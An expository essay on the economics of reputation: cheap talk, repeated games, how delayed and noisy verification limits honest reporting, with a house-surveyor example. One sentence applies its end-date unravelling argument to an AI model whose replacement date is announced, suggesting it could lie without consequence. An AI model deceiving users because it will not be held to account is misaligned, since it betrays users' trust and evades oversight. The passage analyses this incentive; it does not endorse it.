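# Delayed and Noisy Verification of Reports as a Limit on Reputational Discipline

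## Why would anyone believe a report that cannot be checked yet?

Reputational discipline means that an adviser stays honest for fear of losing future trust, without a fine or contract to enforce it. Much of ordinary life depends on it. House buyers rely on surveyors and investors rely on auditors, and both have to act before they know whether the advice was sound. Economists model this as a game between an adviser (the "sender"), who knows something and makes a report, and a listener (the "receiver"), who decides whether to rely on it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies the same theory to AI agents that tell their users how confident they are.

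In the simplest models, the truth comes out immediately and without error. In practice, it often comes out late or with errors, and sometimes never. In *Reputation and Information Lag*, Obara and Bhaskar (2019) remark that economists have studied the accuracy of such information extensively but its timing much less.

### A single report

Most advice is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. For example, a homeowner who only has to describe the roof can say anything, but one who must hand over dated photographs can only leave some out. "Nonverifiable" here means that the claim cannot be checked when the decision is made. The truth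 may still emerge later, and reputation could not work without that possibility.

A seller in *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) illustrates why cheap talk fails when interests conflict. One item in three is good and worth 3 to the customer, and the rest are poor and worth 1. The price is 2, and only the seller knows whether an item is good. If customers took the seller's word, the seller, who earns 1 from any sale, would call every item good, and the claim would carry no information. Customers would then stop buying, because an item is worth 5/3 on average, less than the price. The seller loses too, since an honest seller whom customers believed would make a sale one time in three.

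Game theorists call the result babbling. The adviser's words have no connection with the facts, and the listener ignores them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Babbling is the only equilibrium in some games, such as those where the adviser always wants the listener to say yes, whatever the truth.

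When the conflict of interest is milder, an adviser can still convey some information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding model of the field, found that the adviser in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in, and conveys more as the two parties' preferences get closer. Wolitzky gives an example in which the truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the listener wants to match it, and the adviser wants the listener to land 3/16 above it. When the truth is 0, an honest report leaves the listener 3/16 below the adviser's ideal, while a claim of 1/4 puts the listener only 1/16 above it. The adviser therefore can't be trusted to report the exact value, but a vaguer report of "low" or "high" can still be credible for some probabilities of the four values. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accordingly reject both the view that talk generally leads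 to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

### The example game

Reputation is needed most in the harsh case, where the adviser always wants to be believed. A simple game models this case. In each period, the adviser reports honestly or dishonestly, and the listener relies on the report or ignores it.

| | Listener relies | Listener ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest report** | Adviser gets 1; listener gains | Adviser gets 0; listener gets 0 |
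| **Dishonest report** | Adviser gets 1 + g; listener loses | Adviser gets 0; listener gets 0 |

The temptation, g, is the extra payoff from one false report that the listener believes, on a scale where a period of being honest and trusted is worth 1. This is the "product choice" game from economics, with honesty in place of effort. In Obara and Bhaskar's version, a firm chooses high or low effort, and a customer decides whether to buy without seeing that choice. Their firm also loses money when it chooses high effort and nobody buys. Here, the payoff from an honest report that the listener ignores is 0, as shown in the table, because the reporter loses nothing by making it.

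If the game is played only once, it ends in babbling, where the report conveys no information. The adviser would have a reason to lie if the listener relied on the report, so a listener who foresees this ignores the report.

Repetition changes the sums. Suppose that listeners learn the truth about each report before the next one, and follow the rule that Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, trace to the idiom "fool me once, shame on you": trust until the first lie, then never again. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the adviser puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Lasting honesty is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A lie is worth 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium when

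1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the discount threshold, the lowest discount factor at which honest reporting is an equilibrium. If a lie doubles the period's earnings (g = 1), the threshold is 1/2. If a lie brings in five times as much (g = 4), it is 0.8. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) reaches the same condition for a seller who earns 1 by cheating and 1 − e by making an effort that costs e. Trust holds if δ exceeds e. The general result behind such calculations is the folk theorem, which states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The theorem depends on certain conditions, including what the players can observe.

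A threshold of this kind marks where people can be honest, which doesn't mean they will be. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, lists what repeated play needs if it is to improve on the one-off game: patience, enough information about past actions, and punishments that people would really carry out. The last condition is hard to meet here, because a listener who stops listening to a well-informed adviser suffers too. Kivinen and Kuzmics give the example of a parent who has threatened never again to believe a child but would much rather make up. They prove that if the two parties can renegotiate, the listener cannot get close to its best outcome. The two can still sustain a compromise, such as one where the adviser tells the truth and the listener refrains from using it wholly to its own advantage. A minister who wants a civil servant to be candid may therefore have to make some concessions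 on policy.

Laboratory evidence points the same way. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020), one player saw whether an investment was good or bad and sent a recommendation, and the other then invested fully, partly or not at all. The discount factor was 3/4, high enough for honesty to be an equilibrium. Yet the *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) reports that in the last eight games, senders in fixed pairs admitted to a bad investment only 26% of the time. Over the whole experiment, they recommended bad investments about 11 percentage points less often than senders who kept changing partners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

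When Wilson and Vespa let the pairs chat, admissions rose to 80%. Most chats mentioned a bargain similar to the compromise in Kivinen and Kuzmics: the sender would tell the truth, and the receiver would limit the sender's loss by investing partly even on bad news. Only about 7% of the conversations about that bargain included a clear statement of a punishment. The pairs without chat had apparently failed to agree on how to share the gains from honesty. This contrasts oddly with one-off games, where people consistently convey more information than the theory predicts, as *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) notes.

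This kind of bargain cannot arise in the usual form of the example game, because its listeners are short-lived. Each appears once, knows the public record, and does what is best for itself now. A long-lived listener cares about later periods and can reward or punish over time.

### Late checks and wrong checks

Suppose the check is imperfect. A surveyor inspects one house a month for buyers, and estate agents send her more work if she passes doubtful houses. Each buyer is a short-lived listener, who hires her once and relies on what earlier buyers tell the neighbourhood.

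Her discount factor δ includes the chance that her work continues. If she values a pound next month at 99 pence today and has a 90% chance of still being in business then, δ is about 0.89. If she plans to retire in the spring, δ falls to zero by her last survey.

The verification lag N is the number of periods between a report and the public result of its check, where N = 0 means that the result is out before the next report. If the surveyor passes a house in early April and its faults become known at the end of July, just before her August survey, then N = 3. By then, three other buyers, in May, June and July, have relied on her without knowing how April turned out. Their surveys are pending reports, which listeners have already relied on but whose checks have not yet come back. Obara and Bhaskar describe the same situation with customers who learn about quality by word of mouth and know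 nothing yet about the most recent weeks' goods.

Checks can also be wrong. If a pipe bursts in a house that the surveyor rightly passed and the buyer blames the survey, that is a false alarm. The false alarm rate p is the probability that an honest report gets a bad result. Cabral makes the same point about good products, which sometimes break because the customer was careless; if buyers permanently boycotted every seller after one breakdown, no seller would survive. The detection rate q is the probability that a dishonest report gets a bad result, as when a buyer lifts the floorboards and finds rot that the surveyor chose not to mention. If the buyer lays a carpet over the rot and later sells the house, that is a miss, which has probability 1 − q.

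The strength of a complaint as evidence depends on both rates. The likelihood ratio ℓ is q divided by p. If 40 in 100 dishonest surveys end in complaints and 5 in 100 honest ones do, ℓ is 8, so a complaint makes the odds that the survey was dishonest eight times as high.

Game theorists call it imperfect public monitoring when everyone sees the same noisy record but only the adviser sees the conduct behind it. If each buyer knew only about their own house, the monitoring would be private. Wolitzky explains that private monitoring is much harder to analyze because people no longer share a history on which to base their trust.

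### What the game leaves out

An adviser's temptation to lie changes from one report to the next because it depends on what the adviser privately knows, whereas a firm deciding how hard to work faces much the same choice every day. A surveyor who finds a sound house, for example, has no reason to lie about it. "Honest" in the example game therefore has to mean a policy of reporting whatever one finds, and the payoff of 1 has to be an average over good news and bad.

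A threshold for δ based on average earnings can be too low. In Best and Quigley's example, an honest seller earns 1/3 per period on average. Assume that reviews are prompt and accurate and that nobody buys again after a lie. A seller with a poor item then earns 1 today and nothing later by lying, or nothing today and future sales worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/3 by being honest. The seller stays honest only if δ is at least 3/4. Treating all periods alike would give a threshold of only 2/3, because lying triples average takings and so g = 2. Cabral finds the same effect among borrowers who can run off with a loan. If their returns fluctuate around an unchanged average, lenders can trust them only at a higher δ, because borrowers must keep their promise in the worst period as well as the typical one.

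The example game also omits conscience and competence. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies senders who suffer a psychological cost whenever they lie, and whose listeners do not know how large that cost is. If listeners did know it, the cost would simply lower g in the example game. *The Confidence Game* gives the adviser two hidden traits, honesty and ability. In the example game, an honest adviser's mistakes appear only as a higher false alarm rate.

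### Two meanings of "reputation"

So far, reputation has worked as a threat. Listeners trust the surveyor because everyone, including her, expects them to stop trusting her after a bad result. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, call this the interpretive approach, since the word "reputation" merely describes an equilibrium and adds nothing to the mathematics. Under this approach, even after fifty honest surveys, the next buyer has no more reason to trust her than the first one had, because nobody has learned anything about her.

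In everyday speech, "reputation" usually means a belief about what kind of person one is dealing with. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, people are suspicious of a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform and more confident in one sold by an established jeweller. In models that use this meaning, some advisers are honest by nature, but listeners cannot tell which ones and revise their estimate after every result. A calculating adviser may therefore behave well in order to be taken for an honest one. Cabral prefers to use "trust" for expecting someone to do something and "reputation" for believing someone to be something.

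On either meaning, listeners can respond only to results that have reached them. How much honesty they can expect depends on how late the check comes (N), how noisy it is (p and q), and how much the adviser cares about the future (δ). If a surveyor's reports are checked after three months, she can pass three more bad houses before anyone hears about the first. Whether she is tempted depends on how much she values the years after that.

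## How late can the truth come out before lying pays?

Suppose that checks are late but always right, so they eventually expose every false report and never give an honest report a bad result (q = 1 and p = 0). As before, listeners permanently stop relying on the adviser once a lie becomes public.

### Lying until exposure

Suppose the surveyor's results come out after three more surveys (N = 3), and she passes a rotten house in April. The April result will end her business at the end of July whatever she does in the meantime. In May, an honest survey earns her 1 and a dishonest one earns 1 + g, and buyers will already have left by the time the May result comes out. She therefore loses nothing by lying again in May, June and July.

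In general, an adviser who starts lying can tell N + 1 lies before the first one catches up with her. Together they are worth

(1 + g)(1 + δ + … + δ^N) = (1 + g)(1 − δ^(N+1))/(1 − δ).

Lasting honesty is worth 1/(1 − δ), as it was with prompt checks. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ shows that honesty is an equilibrium when

(1 + g)(1 − δ^(N+1)) ≤ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ (g/(1 + g))^(1/(N+1)).

With N = 0 this is the old threshold, g/(1 + g). It rises quickly with the lag:

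| Discount threshold | N = 0 | N = 4 | N = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| g = 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

It is easy to set the threshold too low by testing only a single lie. An adviser who lies once and then reports honestly gains g today and loses everything from period N + 1 onwards, which is worth δ^(N+1)/(1 − δ). For g = 1 and N = 4, that comparison gives a threshold of 0.755 instead of 0.87. At δ = 0.8, a single lie followed by honesty is worth 4.4, less than the 5 from lasting honesty, but lying in all five periods is worth 6.7.

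Game theorists usually test one deviation at a time, which gives the right answer when reports are checked promptly. But the method works only if a player who has deviated would want to return to good behaviour, and an adviser whose lie has not yet been checked does not want to.

An adviser who has already lied has less left to lose. At δ = 0.9, an adviser with a clean record and g = 1 values her future at 10, and she would not risk it for one lie. Suppose she lies once anyway, and exposure is four reports away. Four more honest reports are worth 3.4 to her and four more lies are worth 6.9, and she earns nothing afterwards in either case. So a single lapse is enough to turn an adviser who was patient enough to be honest into one who lies every time. Only she knows that she has lied. Obara and Bhaskar treat such private knowledge as the main technical difficulty of their model, because a firm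 that has secretly cut its effort can predict the late results better than its customers can.

When the April survey turns out to be false, the buyers who relied on the surveyor in May, June and July have good reason to check under their own floorboards at once.

Courts and regulators can make up for a delay by punishing more severely. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes financial auditing as a setting where the prospect of "delayed but severe punishment" keeps firms truthful. Listeners who can only withdraw their trust don't have this option, because ignoring the adviser for ever is already their harshest punishment. Beyond the threshold, no rule they adopt will keep her honest in every period.

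### Waiting for the result

The neighbourhood could instead refuse to hire the surveyor again until the April result is out. She would then work in April, August and December, and could tell only one lie before exposure instead of four. But her earnings from honest work would fall in the same proportion as her earnings from lying. Honesty would be worth 1/(1 − δ⁴) and a lie 1 + g, so the threshold would still be δ⁴ ≥ g/(1 + g). Waiting protects the buyers of May, June and July from a dishonest surveyor, but it does not make her any more likely to be honest.

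Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, use the same idea to prove a much more general result. If all information arrives within K periods, they divide the game into K + 1 "threads" and have players respond only to what happened earlier in the same thread. The April, August and December surveys would form one thread, and the May, September and January surveys another. Each result arrives before the next period in its thread, so each thread works like a game with no lag, but with a discount factor of δ^(K+1) instead of δ. If players can sustain an outcome without a lag at every sufficiently high discount factor, they can also sustain it with a lag when they are patient enough.

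Economists who study cartels arrived at the same formula. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) consider two firms that share a market at a high price. A firm that undercuts its partner takes the whole profit instead of half, which corresponds to g = 1. If the partner needs T periods to react, the firms can keep the price high only when δ is at least (1/2)^(1/T), which is the adviser's threshold with T = N + 1. The same condition holds if the firms compete only once every T periods. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk. Larger and rarer auctions increased each bidder's gain from undercutting the others and delayed retaliation. This effect helps a government that wants to break up a cartel, but it should worry a client who wants honest advice.

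### The tolerable lag in years

Periods are awkward to compare across professions, since a surveyor may report every month and an auditor once a year. Let r be the yearly rate at which the adviser discounts the future, and h the yearly rate at which the relationship ends for reasons unconnected with her honesty, such as retirement or the closure of her firm. If a period lasts Δ years, δ equals e^(−(r+h)Δ). Write L for the time between a report and the first decision that its result can affect, which is (N + 1)Δ years. Then δ^(N+1) is e^(−(r+h)L), and the condition for honesty becomes

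L ≤ ln(1 + 1/g)/(r + h).

The right-hand side is the longest tolerable lag. The number of reports that the adviser makes in the meantime has dropped out, because more frequent reports increase the takings from lying and from honesty alike. At a discount rate of 10% a year (r = 0.1), the longest tolerable lags are:

| | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 6.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.2 years |
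| g = 4 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |

An ending rate of 0.5 means that the relationship lasts two more years on average. For an adviser who can double her earnings by lying, this cuts the tolerable lag from almost seven years to little more than one. A larger temptation also shortens the lag, but less than proportionally, so quadrupling the temptation cuts the lag to about a third.

The surveyor's monthly δ is about 0.89, and almost all of her impatience comes from the risk that her work will end. With g = 1 she would stay honest at lags of up to six months, so her actual lag of four months is short enough. With g = 4 the limit would be less than two months, and she would lie. If she were certain to stay in business, δ would be 0.99 and the limit with g = 1 would be nearly six years.

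People in laboratory experiments cooperate more when they are likely to play again. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other, and used a random rule to decide whether a pair would play another round. Subjects cooperated 9% of the time in one-off games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4. The theory predicts this increase, although 38% is far from full cooperation.

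A known end date is worse than a random one. If the surveyor has secretly decided to retire in December, the results of her last four surveys will come out when she no longer needs anyone's trust, so she can lie in all of them without consequence. If buyers know the date too, they will ignore those four surveys. She then has no reputation to protect in the survey before them, so buyers ignore that one as well, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies to an AI model whose maker has announced the date of its replacement, if nothing carries over to its successor.

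The relationship can also continue but become less valuable. Ivaldi and colleagues consider the case where outsiders may enter the cartel's market and wipe out its profits for a period, whether or not anyone has cheated. If that happens half the time, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the firms have less to lose from a price war. They show that steady growth in demand works in the opposite direction, with the same effect as a higher discount factor, so the growth rate is subtracted from r + h in the formula above. An adviser with r = 0.1, h = 0 and g = 1 could tolerate a lag of almost 14 years if her business grew by 5% a year, but only 4.6 years if it shrank by 5% a year. They add that a growing market tends to attract new competitors, which may cancel the benefit.

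Only the product of r + h and L matters in the formula, so halving the adviser's impatience helps honesty exactly as much as halving the lag. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) state more generally that when players observe one another perfectly, a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions and a shorter reporting lag all have the same effect. They also found that this equivalence fails when the information is noisy, and that a shorter lag can then make cooperation harder.

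### Patience and the folk theorem

For any finite lag the threshold is below 1, so a patient enough adviser would stay honest. Kivinen and Kuzmics remark that one might expect a folk theorem to hold for repeated cheap talk if the truth eventually comes out. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games in which players see one another's actions accurately but after a fixed, finite delay, which may differ between pairs of players.

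His proof deals with the problem that a second lie may bring no further punishment. After someone deviates, the players carry on as if nothing had happened until the news has reached everyone. They then punish the deviator for long enough to cancel the whole gain, including any from further deviations while the news was spreading. Listeners could likewise ignore a very patient adviser for longer the more of her lies came to light, which would give her a reason to stop after the first. This is possible only if permanent distrust would be more than enough to deter her, because listeners must be able to add punishment for further lies.

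The theorem guarantees only that some discount factor below 1 is high enough. Kinateder found that delay can make equilibria disappear at lower values. In his example, three players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if all cooperate, a lone defector gets 4, and each gets 1 if all defect. With prompt observation, the threat to defect forever after any defection sustains full cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. If two of the three see each other's actions one period late, those two need a δ of at least 0.414, so the delay alone rules out full cooperation when δ is between 1/3 and 0.414.

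The increase is small compared with the adviser's, and in this example the threshold never exceeds 1/2, however long the delay, because somebody always sees a defection at once. That player stops cooperating in the next period, and the defector then gets 2 instead of another 4, even though the remaining player has heard nothing yet. If nobody noticed for a period, the defector would collect 4 twice and the threshold would be 0.58. With longer delays it would approach 1, as the adviser's does. The published version, *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013), adds that players can achieve better outcomes when they take such private information into account. An estate agent who heard about a bad survey within days and quietly stopped recommending the surveyor would have the same effect as the player who sees the defection at once.

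### Uncertain dates

Real checks seldom keep to a timetable. Rot may show itself in the first wet winter or ten years later. For a single lie, the expected penalty is E[δ^T]/(1 − δ), where T is the number of periods until the adviser loses her listeners' trust. The curve δ^T bends upwards: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages over such curves, therefore gives

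E[δ^T] ≥ δ^(E[T]).

An uncertain lag gives a larger expected penalty than a fixed lag with the same average. With δ = 0.8, a fixed lag of N = 4 gives an expected penalty of 1.6, while a lag that is equally likely to be 0 or 8 gives 2.3. Exposure four periods earlier adds more to the penalty than exposure four periods later takes away, because discounting has already made the distant losses small.

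Uncertainty about the lag matters even more when the adviser plans to keep lying. With a fixed lag, her later lies don't expose her any sooner, because the first one always comes out first. With the uncertain lag, each new lie has an even chance of exposure before the next report, however long the first one stays hidden. For g = 1, the threshold falls from 0.87 with the fixed lag to about 0.67. This benefit depends on accurate checks. Obara and Bhaskar find that when results can be wrong, more variation in the lag makes things worse.

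It is doubtful that real advisers weigh uncertain dates this way. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Time Lotteries*, point out that under standard discounting, the same inequality should make people prefer to receive a prize at an uncertain date. They offered subjects choices such as $15 in two weeks, or $15 in either one week (with probability 3/4) or five weeks (with probability 1/4), which also averages two weeks. Most subjects chose the certain date on the first question, and only 3% in one version of the experiment and 10% in the other chose the more uncertain date every time. The experiment used prizes rather than penalties, so it does not show how people feel about an uncertain date of exposure, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the effect.

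### Truths that never come out

Some lies stay hidden for good. Suppose that checks are prompt and never accuse an honest adviser, but that a lie comes to light only with probability q. The adviser gains g from a lie and risks a future worth δ/(1 − δ) with probability q, so honesty requires

g ≤ qδ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + q).

With g = 1, the threshold is 0.50 if every lie is discovered, 0.67 if half of them are and 0.91 if one in ten is.

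Undetected lies raise the threshold less when checks are already slow. At N = 4 and g = 1, letting half of all lies escape detection raises it only from 0.87 to 0.89. An adviser who lies until someone catches her tells many lies, and any of them could expose her, so even if the first goes undetected, one of the next five probably won't.

Fudenberg and colleagues also allow for information that never arrives. In one of their examples, two friends who live far apart mail each other gifts, and the postmark shows which period each gift belongs to. They prove that two sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if the information that does arrive is almost always accurate. In their model, signals go missing at random, and neither player can tell in advance which ones will.

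An adviser often knows which lies are likely to be discovered. A house surveyor may know that damp behind a bathroom wall will show within a year, while a defect under a concrete floor will stay hidden until someone demolishes the house. Her average detection rate might be high enough to keep her honest if she had to follow the same policy in every case. But she can tell the truth about the bathroom and lie about the floor, where the probability of detection, q, is zero and she has no reputational reason to be truthful, however patient she is.

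## What does a noisy check cost, even with a patient adviser?

False alarms, unlike misses, harm an adviser who never lies, because listeners who see a bad result can't tell whether she lied. To isolate the effect of false alarms, suppose checks are prompt again (N = 0), but an honest report gets a bad result with probability p and a dishonest one with a higher probability q.

### Where false alarms come from

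Sometimes the checker is wrong. A builder may mistake condensation for rising damp and tell the buyer about a fault that doesn't exist. A second builder would probably correct the mistake, so buyers can reduce this kind of noise by spending more on checks.

An honest adviser can also be wrong. If the surveyor looks carefully and still misses some rot, a better inspection of the house will show only that her report was false. To tell whether she lied or made a mistake, somebody would have to find out what she saw on the day, perhaps from her notes and photographs.

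Finally, a sound report can turn out badly through luck. Suppose the surveyor correctly tells buyers that each roof has a 90% chance of lasting ten years. One roof in ten will still fail, so buyers who judge her by whether the roof lasted will have a false alarm rate of 0.1, however good she is.

Bad luck also affects dishonest advisers, so it limits what any check of outcomes can achieve. If one report in five turns out badly for reasons unrelated to honesty, even a check that exposes every lie has p = 0.2 and q = 1. The likelihood ratio ℓ can't exceed 5 unless the checker looks at something other than the outcome, such as what the adviser could have known at the time.

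### Price wars without a cheat

Buyers must sometimes withdraw their trust after a bad result, even though everyone expects that the surveyor told the truth. Buyers who believe she is honest might want to forgive every complaint, but then she could lie without risk.

This idea comes from the study of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output or the state of demand, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a rival's cheating. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. A firm that produces too much earns more immediately but makes a return to competition more likely,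 and at the agreed output the two effects balance.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know this, so when the price collapses they know that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms overlooked low prices, holding back output would no longer be in any firm's interest. Once the war has begun, no firm gains by holding back on its own, because its rivals are competing as usual.

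In this model, such price wars help keep a cartel together, although economists had often taken them as evidence that it was falling apart. In one illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars, even though none of them has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter call his study presumptive evidence, and admit that their assumptions fit few industries.

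The neighbourhood could treat the surveyor the same way, by not hiring her for a few months after a complaint and then starting afresh. If results from those months don't count towards her record, she has no reason to be honest during them, so even a buyer who is otherwise sure of her honesty does better not to hire her then.

### The best attainable value

Suppose a lie earns the surveyor one extra period's pay (g = 1) and raises the probability of a bad result from p = 0.05 to q = 0.5. To deter her, such a rule must make a bad result cost her at least 1/(0.5 − 0.05), or about 2.2 periods' pay. An honest surveyor still gets a bad result one time in twenty, so she loses about 0.11 of a period's pay per period on average and keeps 0.89.

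The general formula takes two equations. Let v be the adviser's average payoff per period under the best rule, so that permanent trust is worth 1. Listeners keep trusting her after a good result. After a bad one, they hold a public lottery, and with probability π they stop trusting her for good. The value equation is

v = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − pπ)v.

The first term is this period's pay, which has a weight of 1 − δ in the average. The second is her future, which she keeps unless a false alarm and an unlucky draw end it. A lie brings in g now and raises the probability of losing that future from pπ to qπ. She is therefore honest if

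(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)πv.

This is the incentive constraint. Listeners should choose the smallest π that satisfies it, since any further withdrawal of trust wastes good advice. The two sides are then equal, so δπv = (1 − δ)g/(q − p). Putting this into the value equation and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = 1 − pg/(q − p) = 1 − g/(ℓ − 1).

Obara and Bhaskar derive the formula in this way for a firm and its customers. Pearce and colleagues found it earlier for partners who share the results of their work.

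The discount threshold follows from the fact that π is a probability and can't exceed 1. At π = 1 the incentive constraint becomes

δ ≥ g/(g + (q − p)v).

With g = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| False alarm rate (p) | Likelihood ratio (ℓ) | Best value (v) | Discount threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 | none |

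For a very patient surveyor who works once a month, the shortest suspension that deters lying at p = 0.05 is about two and a half months. She is always honest but still gets a complaint after every twenty surveys on average, so she works for twenty months out of every twenty-two and a half. At p = 0.2, she gets a complaint after every five surveys on average and each suspension has to last ten months, so she spends two thirds of her career idle.

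At p = 0.3, no suspension is long enough. A longer one makes each complaint more costly, but it also makes an honest career less valuable, so the surveyor has less to lose by lying. The two effects together mean that the expected penalty for a lie always stays below ℓ − 1 periods' pay. That is 0.67 here, and the lie is worth 1. Honesty is therefore possible only if

ℓ > 1 + g.

This condition is hard to meet. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which customers see a good signal two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort. On the adviser's scale, g = 1 and ℓ = 2, so v is zero. The firm exerts low effort in every period, however patient it is, even though customers learn a good deal about its conduct from each signal.

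For the surveyor whose complaints have a likelihood ratio of 8 (p = 0.05 and q = 0.4), whether she stays honest depends on the temptation, g. With g = 1, v is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.77, so her discount factor of 0.89 is high enough. With g = 4, v falls to 0.43 and the threshold rises to 0.96, so she would lie. Once g reaches 7, complaints can't keep any surveyor honest.

### What the formula assumes

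Buyers could use a rule other than the lottery, such as allowing three complaints before dropping the surveyor, or letting old complaints lapse. Obara and Bhaskar prove that no such rule can give her more than v, as long as listeners are short-lived and everyone uses pure strategies, so nobody privately randomises between honesty and dishonesty. Since v is the most she can get, listeners can't offer her anything better after a good result. They can only make bad results worse for her, even though honest advisers get bad results too.

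The assumption that listeners are short-lived matters because a listener who appears once can't reward the adviser later for putting up with a false alarm. *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that short-lived players can reduce the highest payoff a long-lived player can reach when others don't see her actions, even as δ approaches 1. Long-lived listeners can sometimes prevent this loss.

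The formula also holds for two long-lived partners if they always treat each other alike. In Wolitzky's example, each partner earns 2 if both make an effort, and one who shirks alone earns 3. Both see only whether their joint project went well. Suppose it goes well 90% of the time when both work and 60% when one shirks. On the adviser's scale, g is 0.5 and ℓ is 4, so each partner can get at most 83% of the full payoff. A bad result is equally strong evidence against both partners, and they can respond only by ending cooperation that benefits both.

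Partners can sometimes do better with private strategies, which depend on their own past actions as well as the public results. Kandori and Obara (2006) show this for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*. One-off buyers have no past actions of their own on which to base such a strategy. Wolitzky notes that when everyone uses pure strategies, strategies based only on the public record can reproduce any equilibrium outcome, so considering only those strategies excludes no outcomes.

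### Why harsher punishment doesn't remove the loss

The discount factor appears in the threshold but not in the formula for v, so once an adviser is patient enough to be honest, further patience does not reduce the loss.

A patient surveyor loses more if she is dismissed, so buyers can deter her with a smaller chance of dismissal. The smaller chance offsets the larger loss, so an honest surveyor loses the same amount on average however patient she is.

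If buyers ignored this and dismissed her for good after any complaint, greater patience would make things worse. Wolitzky shows that under such a rule the average payoff falls towards zero as δ approaches 1. For g = 1, p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the two rules compare as follows:

| Discount factor (δ) | Value if every bad result ends trust | Value under the best rule | Chance that a bad result ends trust under the best rule |
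|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 3% |

With a false alarm every twenty surveys on average, an honest surveyor lasts less than two years under the harsh rule. She loses little if she hardly cares about anything beyond next year, but nearly everything if she cares about the next thirty years. Under the best rule, when δ is 0.99, buyers act on only about one in forty complaints against her, which is enough to keep her honest.

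The same calculation applies to fines. A fine large enough to deter lying would cost an honest adviser g/(ℓ − 1) per period on average, regardless of its size or how rarely the authorities imposed it. But somebody else receives the money from a fine, whereas nobody gains when listeners ignore good advice.

A smaller temptation does reduce the loss. Green and Porter note that the best cartel gives up some profit in normal times so that its members need fewer or shorter price wars. Buyers could likewise keep the surveyor away from the houses where estate agents have most at stake. Suppose this cost her a quarter of her honest pay but halved g from 1 to 0.5. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, her average payoff would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 on the original scale, because she would spend much less time under suspension.

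### Misses and false alarms

Without false alarms, v is 1 for any positive detection rate. Misses only raise the threshold, which becomes g/(g + q), as it did for lies that may stay hidden. Listeners lose nothing by threatening permanent distrust after a single bad result, because an honest adviser never gets one.

When g = 1, a surveyor needs a discount factor of at least 0.91 under either of two checks: one that catches one lie in ten and never gives a false alarm, and one that catches half of all lies and has a false alarm rate of 0.2. A surveyor who meets this threshold has an average payoff of 1 under the first check and 0.33 under the second, even though the second catches five times as many lies.

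When buyers refuse to hire an honest surveyor, she loses work and they go without a useful survey. In Obara and Bhaskar's model, the equilibrium that is best for the firm is also best for its customers as a group.

When there are false alarms, misses affect the value too, because v depends on the ratio of q to p. Starting from p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, buyers could double ℓ to 20 by catching every lie or by halving the false alarm rate. Either change raises v from 0.89 to 0.95. But catching every lie means catching 50 more lies in every 100, while halving the false alarm rate means clearing only 2.5 more honest reports in every 100. Better detection does lower the threshold further, to 0.53 compared with 0.69, so it is the better choice if the adviser is impatient.

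### How strict should the test be?

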